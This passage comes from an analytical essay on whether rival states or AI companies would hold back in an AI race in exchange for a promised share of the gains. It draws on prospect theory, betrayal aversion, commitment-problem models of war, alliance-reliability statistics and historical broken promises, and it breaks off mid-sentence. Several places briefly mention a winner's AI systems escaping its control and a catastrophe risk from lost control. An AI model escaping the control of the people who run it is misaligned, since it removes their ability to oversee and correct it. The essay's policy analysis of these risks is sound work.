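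Under expected utility, probability weighting is a mistake, but a large discount for a small default risk need not be. Wakker and colleagues' prediction of a 1% discount holds only if the uninsured loss isn't ruinous, and betrayal after an AI race could be ruinous. A 1% chance of betrayal reduces the value of a 5,000-unit promise to 4,592 units under logarithmic utility, an 8% discount, and to 98 units at g = 2. A very cautious government could therefore demand far more compensation than the students did without misjudging any probability. If it also overweighted the risk, it would be counting the same danger twice.

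The surveys were hypothetical, but *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance* (Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues, 2014) found the same reaction with real money. The 181 participants were told that one of them would own a coin collection worth €800, with a 5% risk of theft. The median participant would pay €54 for insurance that always paid and €29 for insurance with a 3% chance of default, although the expected payouts were €40 and €38.80. Each participant had only a small chance of being the owner, and each saw all four policies side by side, which may have drawn attention to the difference in default risk.

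In a preliminary study, Zimmer and colleagues described an insurer's credit rating in words instead of giving a number. The actual default risk for that rating was 0.3% a year, but the average estimate was 8%. The median was 1%, so a minority of very high guesses pulled up the average. A government interpreting a rival's verbal assurances may be even further off.

There is some evidence that companies react in the same way. Insurers can buy cover against hurricanes and earthquakes from a reinsurer, which might go bankrupt, or issue a catastrophe bond, for which investors put up the whole sum in advance. A study of data from 2004 to 2017 found that insurers with weaker reinsurers were more likely to switch to bonds. *Prospect Theory and the Appeal of Catastrophe Bonds* (Sen, 2024) applies the same weighting formula to this choice in a simple model, in which an insurer would pay about 9% more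 to remove a default risk of only 0.05%.

This shows that prospect theory can explain the companies' behaviour, but it may not be the right explanation. A disaster large enough to bankrupt a reinsurer would probably hurt the insurer too, so even a company that weighed probabilities correctly might pay extra for a reliable payout. Sen treats the figures as a rough guide.

### The cost of being betrayed

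A defeated racer and a cheated abstainer may end up with the same resources, but the abstainer has also trusted someone who let it down. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people mind this enough to change their choices. In their experiment a player could take $10 for certain or accept a risk of getting either $15 or $8. They compared three versions with 145 participants:

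- In the trust game, a second player decided the outcome. Giving the first player $15 left the second player with $15, and giving the first player $8 left the second player with $22.
- In the risky dictator game, chance decided the outcome, but the second player received the same amounts as in the trust game.
- In the decision problem, chance decided the outcome and there was no second player.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked the first players how likely the $15 would have to be for them to take the risk. They compared each answer with the actual chance, which the players did not know. Players whose answer was higher than the actual chance received $10, and the others took the risk, so players did best by answering honestly. A player indifferent to risk should answer about 29%, which was also the share of second players who proved trustworthy.

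On average, players asked for 37% in the decision problem, 32% in the risky dictator game and 54% in the trust game. Payments were identical in the risky dictator game and the trust game, so concern about the second player's earnings cannot explain the difference between them. If players valued small sums in proportion to their size, the average answers imply that $8 received through bad luck was worth about $7.65 to them, and $8 received through betrayal about $4.13.

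Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that players might instead dislike losing control, or having to judge whether a stranger is trustworthy. They think betrayal is the better explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had taken a high wage and then shirked. They also note that the low actual chance of getting $15 may have exaggerated the gap. In *Betrayal Aversion*, a later study of Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues again found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when it came from another person. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* put the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

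Betrayal aversion favours racing because it makes the promised share less attractive. It has the same effect as lowering the abstainer's floor without changing the racer's. Suppose that ending with 1 unit through betrayal feels as bad as ending with half a unit through defeat, roughly the proportion in the first experiment. With an even chance of winning and logarithmic utility, the break-even q rises from 0.541 to 0.575. At g = 2 it rises from 0.500 to 0.750. Caution and betrayal aversion therefore reinforce each other, and a party can have a reason to race even when its material position would be the same either way.

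Caring about being wronged isn't necessarily a mistake. Resentment can be useful, because people are less likely to cheat someone who will try to punish them. But resentment is a poor basis for a government's decision about the risk of subordination. Citizens who have lost their freedom gain little from having lost it in a fair contest, and they may have no way to punish a winner with a decisive strategic advantage.

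The players in these experiments risked a few dollars of their own money with an anonymous stranger, so the results are weak evidence about states. Leaders may feel betrayal more strongly because voters would blame them for having believed the rival, and a company's directors could face lawsuits for the same reason. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly and often expect to be cheated. That expectation might make a breach less painful, but it would also mean that q was low to begin with.

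### Gains, losses and the reference point

In prospect theory, people overweight small probabilities and also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. As Sen explains, the reference point can be something else. Someone legally required to buy insurance may treat being insured as the reference point, while someone who can choose may use being uninsured.

A loss feels worse than a gain of the same size feels good, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. People therefore tend to be cautious about gains, taking $500 instead of an even chance of $1,000. With losses they tend to gamble, taking an even chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $500, because losing $1,000 doesn't feel twice as bad as losing $500. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88.

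In the 10,000-unit race with both floors at 1, the reference point changes how reliable the promise must be. The table leaves out probability weighting and assumes an even chance of winning.

| What the party treats as normal | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| Today's holdings (10 units) | 0.92 |
| The promised share (5,000 units) | 0.72 |
| Total victory (10,000 units) | 1.10 (never) |

A party that measures outcomes against total victory counts anything less as a loss. Getting half of the future economy is then a loss of 5,000 units, with a value of about −4,048. Racing, with an even chance of losing nothing or 9,999 units, has a value of about −3,725. The party would therefore race even if its half were guaranteed, whereas a party with logarithmic utility would take 100 units for certain instead of the same gamble.

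A party that measures outcomes against the promised share sees racing as an even chance of gaining or losing about 5,000 units, and the loss feels more than twice as bad as the gain feels good. It therefore holds back at a lower q than the other parties do. This suggests that a sharing agreement would be easier to maintain than to negotiate, since the parties might come to regard their shares as normal. It also suggests that a party would react strongly to any sign that it might lose its share.

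Tversky and Kahneman's estimates came from bets of at most a few hundred dollars, and nobody knows whether they apply to a thousandfold change in wealth. So the order of the results in the table is more informative than the exact figures. Even in the first row, the party is much less willing to hold back than one with logarithmic utility, because the estimated curve for gains is almost straight.

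Political language can influence the reference point. President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins encourages Americans to treat victory as the normal outcome and an equal share as a defeat. The United States also leads today, so its officials may see parity with China as a loss. Drexler advises judging the whole expansion from today's holdings, and from that reference point the same equal share is a 500-fold gain.

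A party that changes its mind when someone describes the same outcomes differently is making a mistake, so judging outcomes against a reference point is usually a bias. The exception is when rank affects security. A leading country that accepts parity may lose its ability to deter a rival, and that loss belongs in the calculation of its floor.

Government analysts can describe each option in more than one way, which should reduce the influence of a badly chosen reference point. But the money managers in Wakker and colleagues' survey wanted almost as large a discount as the students did, so professional experience doesn't reliably remove this kind of error. Analysts can do even less about a leader who gambles for resurrection. That leader also takes risks to avoid a loss, but the loss of office is real, and a more accurate description of the deal won't prevent it.

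## Why a promised share may not be delivered

Describing a deal better doesn't make the other side more likely to honour it. The comparisons so far have taken q, the chance that the winner delivers the promised share, as given, but a party has to estimate q, and to do that it has to ask why promises between rivals fail. One cause that political scientists have studied closely is the commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep a promise.

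### Why growing stronger weakens a promise

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why they sometimes don't. One reason he gives is that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength. The other, which applies even when the two sides know everything about each other, is that nobody can enforce a settlement that suits both now but that one side will later gain by breaking.

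Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often manage without a sheriff, because whoever cheats loses the other's future cooperation. That doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is killed can't respond by withdrawing cooperation.

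In his main model, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. The rising state proposes each division, and the declining state can accept it or go to war, after which the winner takes everything. Suppose each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10 today, and each side loses 1 by fighting. If the two are equally strong, war is worth 4 to each of them, which is half of 10, minus the 1 lost by fighting. An equal division in every period would be worth 5 to each, so both would choose it if someone could enforce it.

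Now suppose that the rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 50% to 90% in the next period and stay there.

1. From then on, war will be worth nothing to the declining state, because a 10% chance of 10 only covers the cost of fighting.
2. The rising state will then be able to demand the whole of every division, and the declining state will have no better option than to accept.
3. A promise made today to demand less is worthless, because nothing will hold the rising state to it.
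4. The most the rising state can do is give up all of this period's division at once, which is worth 1.
5. The declining state can get 4 by fighting now, so it fights.

In general, the declining state prefers war if

δ × m2 − m1 > c × (1 − δ)²

where m1 and m2 are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the weight on the next period, and c is the declining state's cost of war. In the example the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

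In this model, the states go to war even though neither lies, misjudges the other or has unusual ambitions. The declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", and Fearon stresses that it doesn't expect an attack. An abstainer has the same fear, since a winner could leave it subordinate without attacking it.

Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. Austria and Germany feared how Russia would behave in the Balkans once its army had grown. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He argues that this made Germany more willing to risk war, but doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

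### How much a rising power can credibly promise

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one condition explains several versions of the problem. It uses the amount that each side could secure for itself by force. If M1 and M2 are those amounts and B is the total value at stake, bargaining breaks down when

δ × M1(next period) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)]

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus, the amount peace would save. In the example each side can secure 4 out of 10 now, so the surplus is 2. The rising state will be able to secure 8 in the next period, so the left side is nine-tenths of 8, minus 4, or 3.2. That is larger than the surplus, so no deal holds.

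Powell's reasoning also limits what a rising state can credibly promise. It will never settle for less than it could take, so it can offer only what is left. Once it can take 8 out of 10, the remaining 2 are worth 1.8 today. Even if it also gives up everything being divided now, its offer comes to 2.8, less than the 4 that the declining state could get by fighting. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 70%, it could credibly offer up to 4.6, and the two could make a deal. In this example, a deal is possible as long as that chance rises no higher than about 77%.

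A rising state may grow stronger for reasons unconnected with the deal, such as faster economic growth. Powell also considers disputes over sources of strength, like the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, where each concession weakens the party that makes it and invites another demand. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, this leads to war only if some concession shifts power abruptly. If every small concession shifts power slightly, the weaker side gives way step by step and never has a reason to fight. A mountain pass can cause an abrupt shift, because whoever holds it gains a sudden advantage. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, Powell calculates that the shift must be at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain.

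Holding back in an AI race is this kind of concession because the party gives up the capability that would have let it insist on its promised share. If it slows down slightly, it may get slightly worse terms each year. If it falls so far behind that its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, the rival decides what the party receives afterwards.

### When the winner has nothing to fear

States usually keep agreements partly to avoid sanctions and a bad reputation. Forethought points out that these threats don't deter a power that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking its word. No court could hold it to the agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's work to the approach of superintelligence, rates commitment problems as a greater danger than hidden information.

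In the 10,000-unit example, a winner that hands over the promised share keeps 5,000 units, while one that refuses keeps 10,000 minus whatever it loses by refusing. If the winner cares only about its average resources, it will hand over the share only if it would lose at least 5,000 units by refusing. If sabotage, resistance and sanctions could take just 100 units from it, it has no selfish reason to hand over more than 100. A party with logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning values racing at exactly 100 units, so the promise would give it no reason to hold back.

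The promise is therefore least reliable when the rival's lead is decisive, which is the case it was meant for. Suppose a party thinks its rival's eventual lead is as likely to be modest as decisive, and expects the rival to honour the promise 95% of the time with a modest lead and 30% of the time with a decisive one. The promise is then 62.5% reliable on average, above the 54.1% that a party with logarithmic utility needs at even odds. But a modest lead would not have left the party subordinate even if it had raced and lost, so it needs insurance only against a decisive lead, where the promise is 30% reliable.

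A cautious winner has some reason to deliver the promised share if refusing could go badly wrong. Suppose a failed attempt to keep everything would leave it with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, it would refuse only if it was at least 92.5% sure of succeeding, and at g = 2 only if it was 99.99% sure. The concave utility that makes the share attractive to the weaker side therefore also restrains the stronger one, but it does not restrain a winner that cannot fail, however cautious that winner is.

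The winner might also want to keep its word. At g = 2, going from 5,000 units to 10,000 adds only about a ninetieth as much utility as going from 10 units to 11, so even a slight preference for honesty could be enough to make it share. This is the best reason to think that q is well above zero even for a decisive winner.

A winner may care about control as well as wealth. A former rival with 5,000 units could use them to rebuild its AI programme, so handing over the share could put the winner's position at risk. The winner may be willing to send goods and money but not chips, models or anything else that would let the abstainer defend itself. An abstainer that wanted security would then receive only part of what it was promised.

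### Other ways for the promise to fail

A promised share can be lost even if the leader who made the promise intends to keep it, because a successor who never agreed to the deal may abandon it. If each new leader had a 5% chance of abandoning the deal, the deal would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten changes of leader. New owners or directors could also abandon a promise made by a company.

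Even the leader who signed may turn against the deal for domestic reasons. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power decides whether to fight, and victory improves its chance of staying in power. Suppose a country would win a war 90% of the time, the war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and the ruling faction takes 80% of the country's income. If the faction has a 50% chance of keeping power under peace and a 90% chance after a victory, no division of the stakes satisfies both the faction and the rival, even though the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement.

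A secret breakout mainly threatens joint restraint, in which each side relies on the other to hold back too. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models two states that can build weapons in any period and attack at any time. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. The two states are stable only when neither could reach that ratio by building one more weapon while the other built none, so each needs more than 1/(m − 1) weapons.

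If an attacker needs twice as many weapons as its rival to win, two units each are enough to prevent either side from winning by adding one more. If it needs only 10% more, each side needs eleven. If neither side has any, a single unit brings victory. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a complete halt is less stable than a balance between two large arsenals.

Poor monitoring raises the stable level further. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many weapons as its rival and could build four units before the rival noticed, each side would need nine units for stability instead of three. Forethought worries that the technologies needed to break away could be easy to build up in secret. The danger is greater if a small lead in AI can grow by itself.

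The parties may also disagree about what they promised. They would have to sign before knowing what AI will produce, so "half" could mean half of the income, half of the computing power or half of the territory in space. If they agreed to settle the details later, the terms would reflect who was stronger by then. Forethought makes this point about fixed-term deals, which may also encourage both sides to race for a better position before the next negotiation. Common law courts also generally won't enforce a company's promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

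Finally, a winner may be willing to pay and unable to. Its AI systems could escape its control, a war could destroy the wealth it meant to share, or a government could seize a company that had made a pledge. If the leader's programme carried the 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model, q could not exceed 85%, however honest the leader was. (A party that raced would face such a risk too, so this lowers the value of both choices.)

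The three arrangements differ in how exposed they are to each kind of failure.

| Failure | Buy-out | Joint restraint | Winner's pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reneging | Serious, since the abstainer has little power to respond | Limited while neither side is ahead | Serious if the winner's lead is decisive |
| Change of leadership | Serious if payments run for decades | A successor may withdraw, but the other side can restart | New owners or directors may disown the pledge |
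| Secret breakout | Minor, since the leader builds openly | Serious | None, since everyone keeps building |
| Disputed terms | What counts as the share | What counts as holding back | Who has won, and what counts as a windfall |
| Inability to pay | The leader may lose control of its AI | Less likely while both hold back | The winner may lose control or be taken over |

Four of these failures are serious possibilities for a buy-out. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each, independently of the others, it would have a 66% chance of delivering the share. For a party with logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning the race, that is high enough to make holding back better than racing if the party would end up with 1 unit whether it held back and was cheated or raced and lost. It is slightly too low if the party would still have 1 unit after being cheated but would keep 10 after losing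 the race.

### How often allies keep their promises

Nobody has ever had to share the gains from winning an AI race, so we have no direct record for estimating q. The closest large body of evidence concerns military alliances, in which states promise to help each other in war and no court can force them to do it.

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) counted only wars that triggered the specific promises in each treaty, and found that states kept those promises 74.5% of the time. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) also put the rate at about 75%. In the 1980s, Alan Ned Sabrosky had counted any war in which an ally was fighting, whether or not the treaty covered it. He found that allies fought alongside each other in only 27% of cases, stayed out in 61% and fought on opposite sides in 12%, according to The Strategist's *Do alliances work?*.

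*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) describes how Leeds and colleagues coded whether allies kept their promises, using data from 1816 to the Second World War. They counted an ally as reliable if it fought beside its partner as promised, stayed neutral as promised, or fought for its partner when it had promised only neutrality. They counted a promise as broken if the ally fought against its partner or failed to send the help it had promised.

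Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used much the same rules in a 2018 study but extended the period to 2003. To count as having fought, a state had to suffer at least 100 battle deaths or contribute at least 1,000 troops. They found that states kept only 50% of their promises overall, and 41% of their promises to defend an ally.

| Study | Period | Cases counted | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Any war in which an ally fought | 27% |
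| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Wars that triggered the treaty | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | Wars that triggered the treaty | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | Wars that triggered the treaty | 41% |

Most of the gap between the last two studies seems to come from the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of an alliance before then in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data and 43 afterwards. She also reports that defence pacts were honoured 13.95% of the time, without giving the period. That matches 6 out of 43, so it probably refers to the later years. The overall rate is 41.18%, or 42 out of 102, which would mean that 36 of the 59 promises tested before 1945 (61%) were kept.

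Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over 200 years. They find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but trace this to a small number of closely related cases, so a few conflicts have a large influence on the post-1945 figure.

Storm argues that the later figure is misleading for other reasons. By the usual coding, the United States failed to keep its alliance promises every time they were tested between 1945 and 2003, but they were tested only five times. Two of the tests came from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which it had promised to defend. Another was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted supply convoys but did not enter the fighting. Most of America's bilateral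 defence treaties commit it only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

The sample may also contain too many weak alliances, because strong ones discourage attacks and so are tested by war less often. Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The recorded rates may therefore understate how reliable alliances are in general.

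A promised share would have no such filter, since the promise would fall due whenever someone won. In other ways it should be easier to keep than a promise to fight, because the winner would be paying out of enormous wealth instead of risking its soldiers' lives. But an ally that breaks its promise still has to deal with states that will remember, and a decisive winner might not. In an article for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, Nieman and Gibler argue that reliability depends more on geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege than on a country's domestic institutions. A decisive winner would have every opportunity to renege.

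Taken as rough guesses at q, these rates lead to different decisions. A party with logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning would hold back at 74.5%, whether a defeated racer kept 1 unit or 10. At two-thirds it would hold back only if the racer kept 1, and at 50% it would race in either case. At 14%, even a party with a 10% chance of winning would hold back only if a defeated racer would fare no better than a party that held back and was denied its share.

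### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994).

The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and "existing borders", and to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. They also promised to avoid "economic coercion designed to subordinate to their own interest" Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights. In the fourth clause, they promised to "seek immediate United Nations Security Council action to provide assistance to Ukraine" if it suffered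 or was threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless attacked, and to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments, according to excerpts in OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

The Budapest Memorandum did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that its political and economic promises mattered most to Ukraine's leaders, but did little more than repeat what the signatories already owed Ukraine under the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The promise of Security Council action was also weak, because Russia could veto any resolution.

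Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not use force against it. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and sent weapons, more than the text required. Ukraine lost territory and many thousands of lives even though two of the three signatories kept their word.

Governments also disagreed about whether the memorandum was binding. In March 2014 President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had no binding agreements. In February 2022, the day after Ukraine's president invoked the memorandum at a conference in Munich, the German ambassador to Ukraine said that it was not legally binding. An article from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, described it as peculiar that Germany, which hadn't signed the memorandum, was among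 the first to say so.

Ukraine did receive some of what it was promised. Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and Russian forces did not seize Ukrainian territory for 19 years. Russia delivered the fuel, which was due soon after the deal, but eventually broke its open-ended promise of security.

The case is less clear as an argument against giving up the weapons. In 1994 Ukraine had to choose between a doubtful promise and an arsenal it could not yet use. To keep a usable arsenal, it would have needed to replace Russia's control systems and maintain the warheads at great expense, under pressure from both Moscow and Washington. It might have succeeded, and Russia might then have left it alone.

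### Libya after disarmament

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. American aircraft carried away much of the nuclear equipment the following month. President Bush said that leaders who abandoned such weapons would find a path to better relations with the United States. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

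In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and an armed uprising began. In March the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and two days later the United States, Britain and France started bombing Libyan forces. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry had described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it.

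Whether anyone broke a promise to Gaddafi depends on what he was promised. The public statements of 2003 offered better relations and an end to isolation, which Libya got for about seven years. They did not offer him protection against a revolt, or permission to suppress one by any means. When the revolt came in 2011, different leaders were in office in Washington and London, and they decided how to respond.

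Libya's nuclear programme was also years away from a weapon in 2003. If Gaddafi had continued it, he might have had a deterrent by 2011, or he might have faced an attack or further sanctions much sooner. The bargain protected a ruler more than a country, and many Libyans welcomed the intervention that ended his rule. But other rulers could conclude that a government which disarms may lose the means to deter its enemies, even if nobody planned to deceive it.

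### Promises that AI companies have changed

Two promises by AI companies are closer to the subject, though neither was a deal between rivals. When OpenAI created a company to raise money in 2019, it capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. This was close to a winner's pledge, since the non-profit's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone.

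OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace the caps with ordinary shares, and completed the change in October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation is also entitled to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Leaving that right aside, the new arrangement gives the foundation more in ordinary outcomes and less in extreme ones. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take at most $1 trillion between them. If the company were worth $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps but would hold $130 billion under the new arrangement. If the company were worth $100 trillion, the foundation would have received $99 trillion under the caps but would now hold $26 trillion. The foundation would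 get the same amount under both arrangements if the company were worth about $1.35 trillion.

The cap would have mattered most if one company captured a very large part of the economy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that it made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He may be right about the market, but a promise meant for a world where one company dominates is of little use if the company can withdraw it before anyone knows whether that will happen.

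Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This removes the pause in a close race, when pausing would set the company back most and rivals would most want to know that it would stop.

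Both companies announced their changes, and both answered to courts and regulators. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's plans, and after talks with them the company gave up an earlier proposal to end the non-profit's control. In Fearon's model promises fail when power shifts, but these promises changed under ordinary competitive pressure while the race was still going on.

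### Why these cases are a poor guide to q

People remember Ukraine and Libya because their bargains, like Carthage's, ended in violence, while promises that hold attract much less attention. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the same years as Ukraine and received nearly identical assurances from the same three powers. Russia has invaded neither, so it has openly broken one of three similar promises about territory. But Belarus and Kazakhstan also stayed much closer to Moscow than Ukraine did, so Russia has had less reason to break its promises to them.

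None of the three recent cases involved a winner that nobody could challenge. Russia expected sanctions when it took Crimea, and later faced an army with Western weapons. The coalition that attacked Libya needed the Security Council's consent, and OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general. These parties changed or broke their promises despite such constraints. A winner with a decisive advantage might face none, which suggests that q would be lower. But it would also have far less to fear from the party it had promised to pay, and far more wealth to pay with, which suggests that q would be higher.

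Any estimate of the chance that a promised share will be delivered therefore has to be a wide range, and a party averse to ambiguity would act on the lowest value in it. If that value were 14%, the rate at which defence pacts were honoured after 1945, a party with logarithmic utility and equal floors would hold back only if the lowest plausible estimate of its own chance of winning was below about 13%.

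## What happens when both sides distrust the promise

The chance q that a rival keeps its promise depends partly on what it expects the other side to do. Under joint restraint, each side has a strong reason to break the agreement if it thinks the other is about to. A government may therefore face a low q even when its rival has no wish to cheat, because the rival may fear being cheated first. Modelling the choice as a two-party game captures this mutual dependence.

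### The 10,000 units as a game

Suppose two equally capable parties each decide whether to race or hold back, and neither learns the other's choice until it is too late to respond. If both hold back, they divide the 10,000 units equally. If only one races, it takes everything and leaves the other with 1 unit. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Here q is the chance that the rival holds back too. In base-10 logarithms, a party's payoffs are:

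| Its own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3.70 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A party has two motives for racing. Greed is the gain from racing while the rival holds back, which is 4 − 3.70, or 0.30. Fear is the loss from holding back while the rival races, which is 2 − 0, or 2.0. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both parties race, and each ends up with a gamble worth 100 units when it could have had 5,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

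Concave utility weakens greed far more than fear. A risk-neutral party would gain 5,000 units by exploiting its rival and lose about as much by being exploited, so the two motives are about equally strong. With logarithmic utility, fear is more than six times as strong as greed, and at g = 2 it is about 5,000 times as strong. Drexler argues that great abundance leaves little reason to grab a larger share. This argument addresses greed, but it does much less to reassure a party that expects its rival to grab everything.

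In the earlier case, a party with logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning would hold back if the promise was 54% reliable. In this game, it races even if it trusts its rival completely, because its chance of winning is no longer fixed. If it races alone, it is certain to win, so a more trustworthy rival is also easier to exploit.

### How much trust restraint needs

These payoffs leave out other harms of racing, such as a greater risk of war or of losing control of the technology. Let d be the utility a party loses from these harms by racing, whatever its rival does. With base-10 logarithms, a d of 0.30 is equivalent to halving everything the racer might end up with, and a d of 1 to dividing it by ten.

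Holding back is now worth 3.70q. Racing is worth 4q + 2(1 − q) − d, which simplifies to 2 + 2q − d. Holding back is better when

q > (2 − d) / 1.70

| Cost of racing (d) | Fraction of resources the racer keeps | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 1.18 (never) |
| 0.30 | A half | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | About a third | 0.88 |
| 1 | A tenth | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | About a thirtieth | 0.29 |
| 2 | A hundredth | 0 |

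If d is below 0.30, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint isn't worthwhile however much the sides trust each other. If d is between 0.30 and 2, each side would rather hold back if its rival does, but race if its rival races. This trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing, in which neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both prefer the first outcome, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other enough.

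A fairly small risk of catastrophe can remove the incentive to race while the rival holds back. Suppose racing might leave a party with a thousandth of a unit. With logarithmic utility, a 4.3% chance of this is enough to cancel the gain from racing alone, and at g = 2, one chance in ten million is enough. But with a one-in-a-million chance, a party with g = 2 would still race unless it was 99.8% sure that its rival would hold back. It gains nothing by racing alone, so it races only because it fears that its rival will race.

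### Small doubts can start a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They rank being at a rival's mercy and human extinction together as the worst outcomes.

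They then argue that on these assumptions even a successful race risks a preventive attack, loss of control and a seizure of power at home, so each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Their proposed bargain includes no promised share, because each side promises only not to build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman's example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (This reading of their printed grid assumes that the second number in each cell is the row player's payoff.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, and that states that recognise each other as rational might need little checking.

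A trust dilemma requires only that joint restraint be better than racing alone, but the low need for trust comes from making it five times as good. In the 10,000-unit game, the trust needed is 88% at d = 0.5. Each state must also know how dangerous its rival thinks racing is. Suppose instead that each state knows its own d, but only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

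1. A rival whose d is below 0.30 will race whatever it expects. That is 15% of possible rivals, so q can be at most 0.85.
2. At that level of trust, only a party whose d is above 0.56 will hold back. The rival can work this out too, so 28% of possible rivals will race and q falls to 0.72.
3. Now only a party whose d is above 0.77 will hold back, which means that 39% of possible rivals will race and q falls to 0.61.
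4. The same reasoning continues until nobody whose d is below 2 holds back.

Even if both parties had a d of 1, so that each needed to be only 59% sure of the other to hold back, they would still race. The small chance that a rival is reckless makes cautious parties race, and knowing this makes parties that are more cautious still race too. If both sides knew that neither had a d below 0.5, no possible rival would be certain to race, and joint restraint could hold. But racing would also remain stable, so they would still have to convince each other that they had chosen restraint.

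Katzke and Futerman distinguish two ways to do this. A binding commitment changes the payoffs so that a state loses by cheating, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Verification raises q without changing the payoffs, by letting each side see what the other is doing.

### When a party that pauses can still win

In their model of a mutual pause, Roussel and colleagues treat the loser differently. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1. Losing control of the technology reduces every state's payoff by C, which can be greater than 1. A state that pauses might still win, with a chance that depends on how far ahead it was. Racing improves that chance but brings the 15% risk of catastrophe.

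For two equally capable states, with W at 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then give three ranges:
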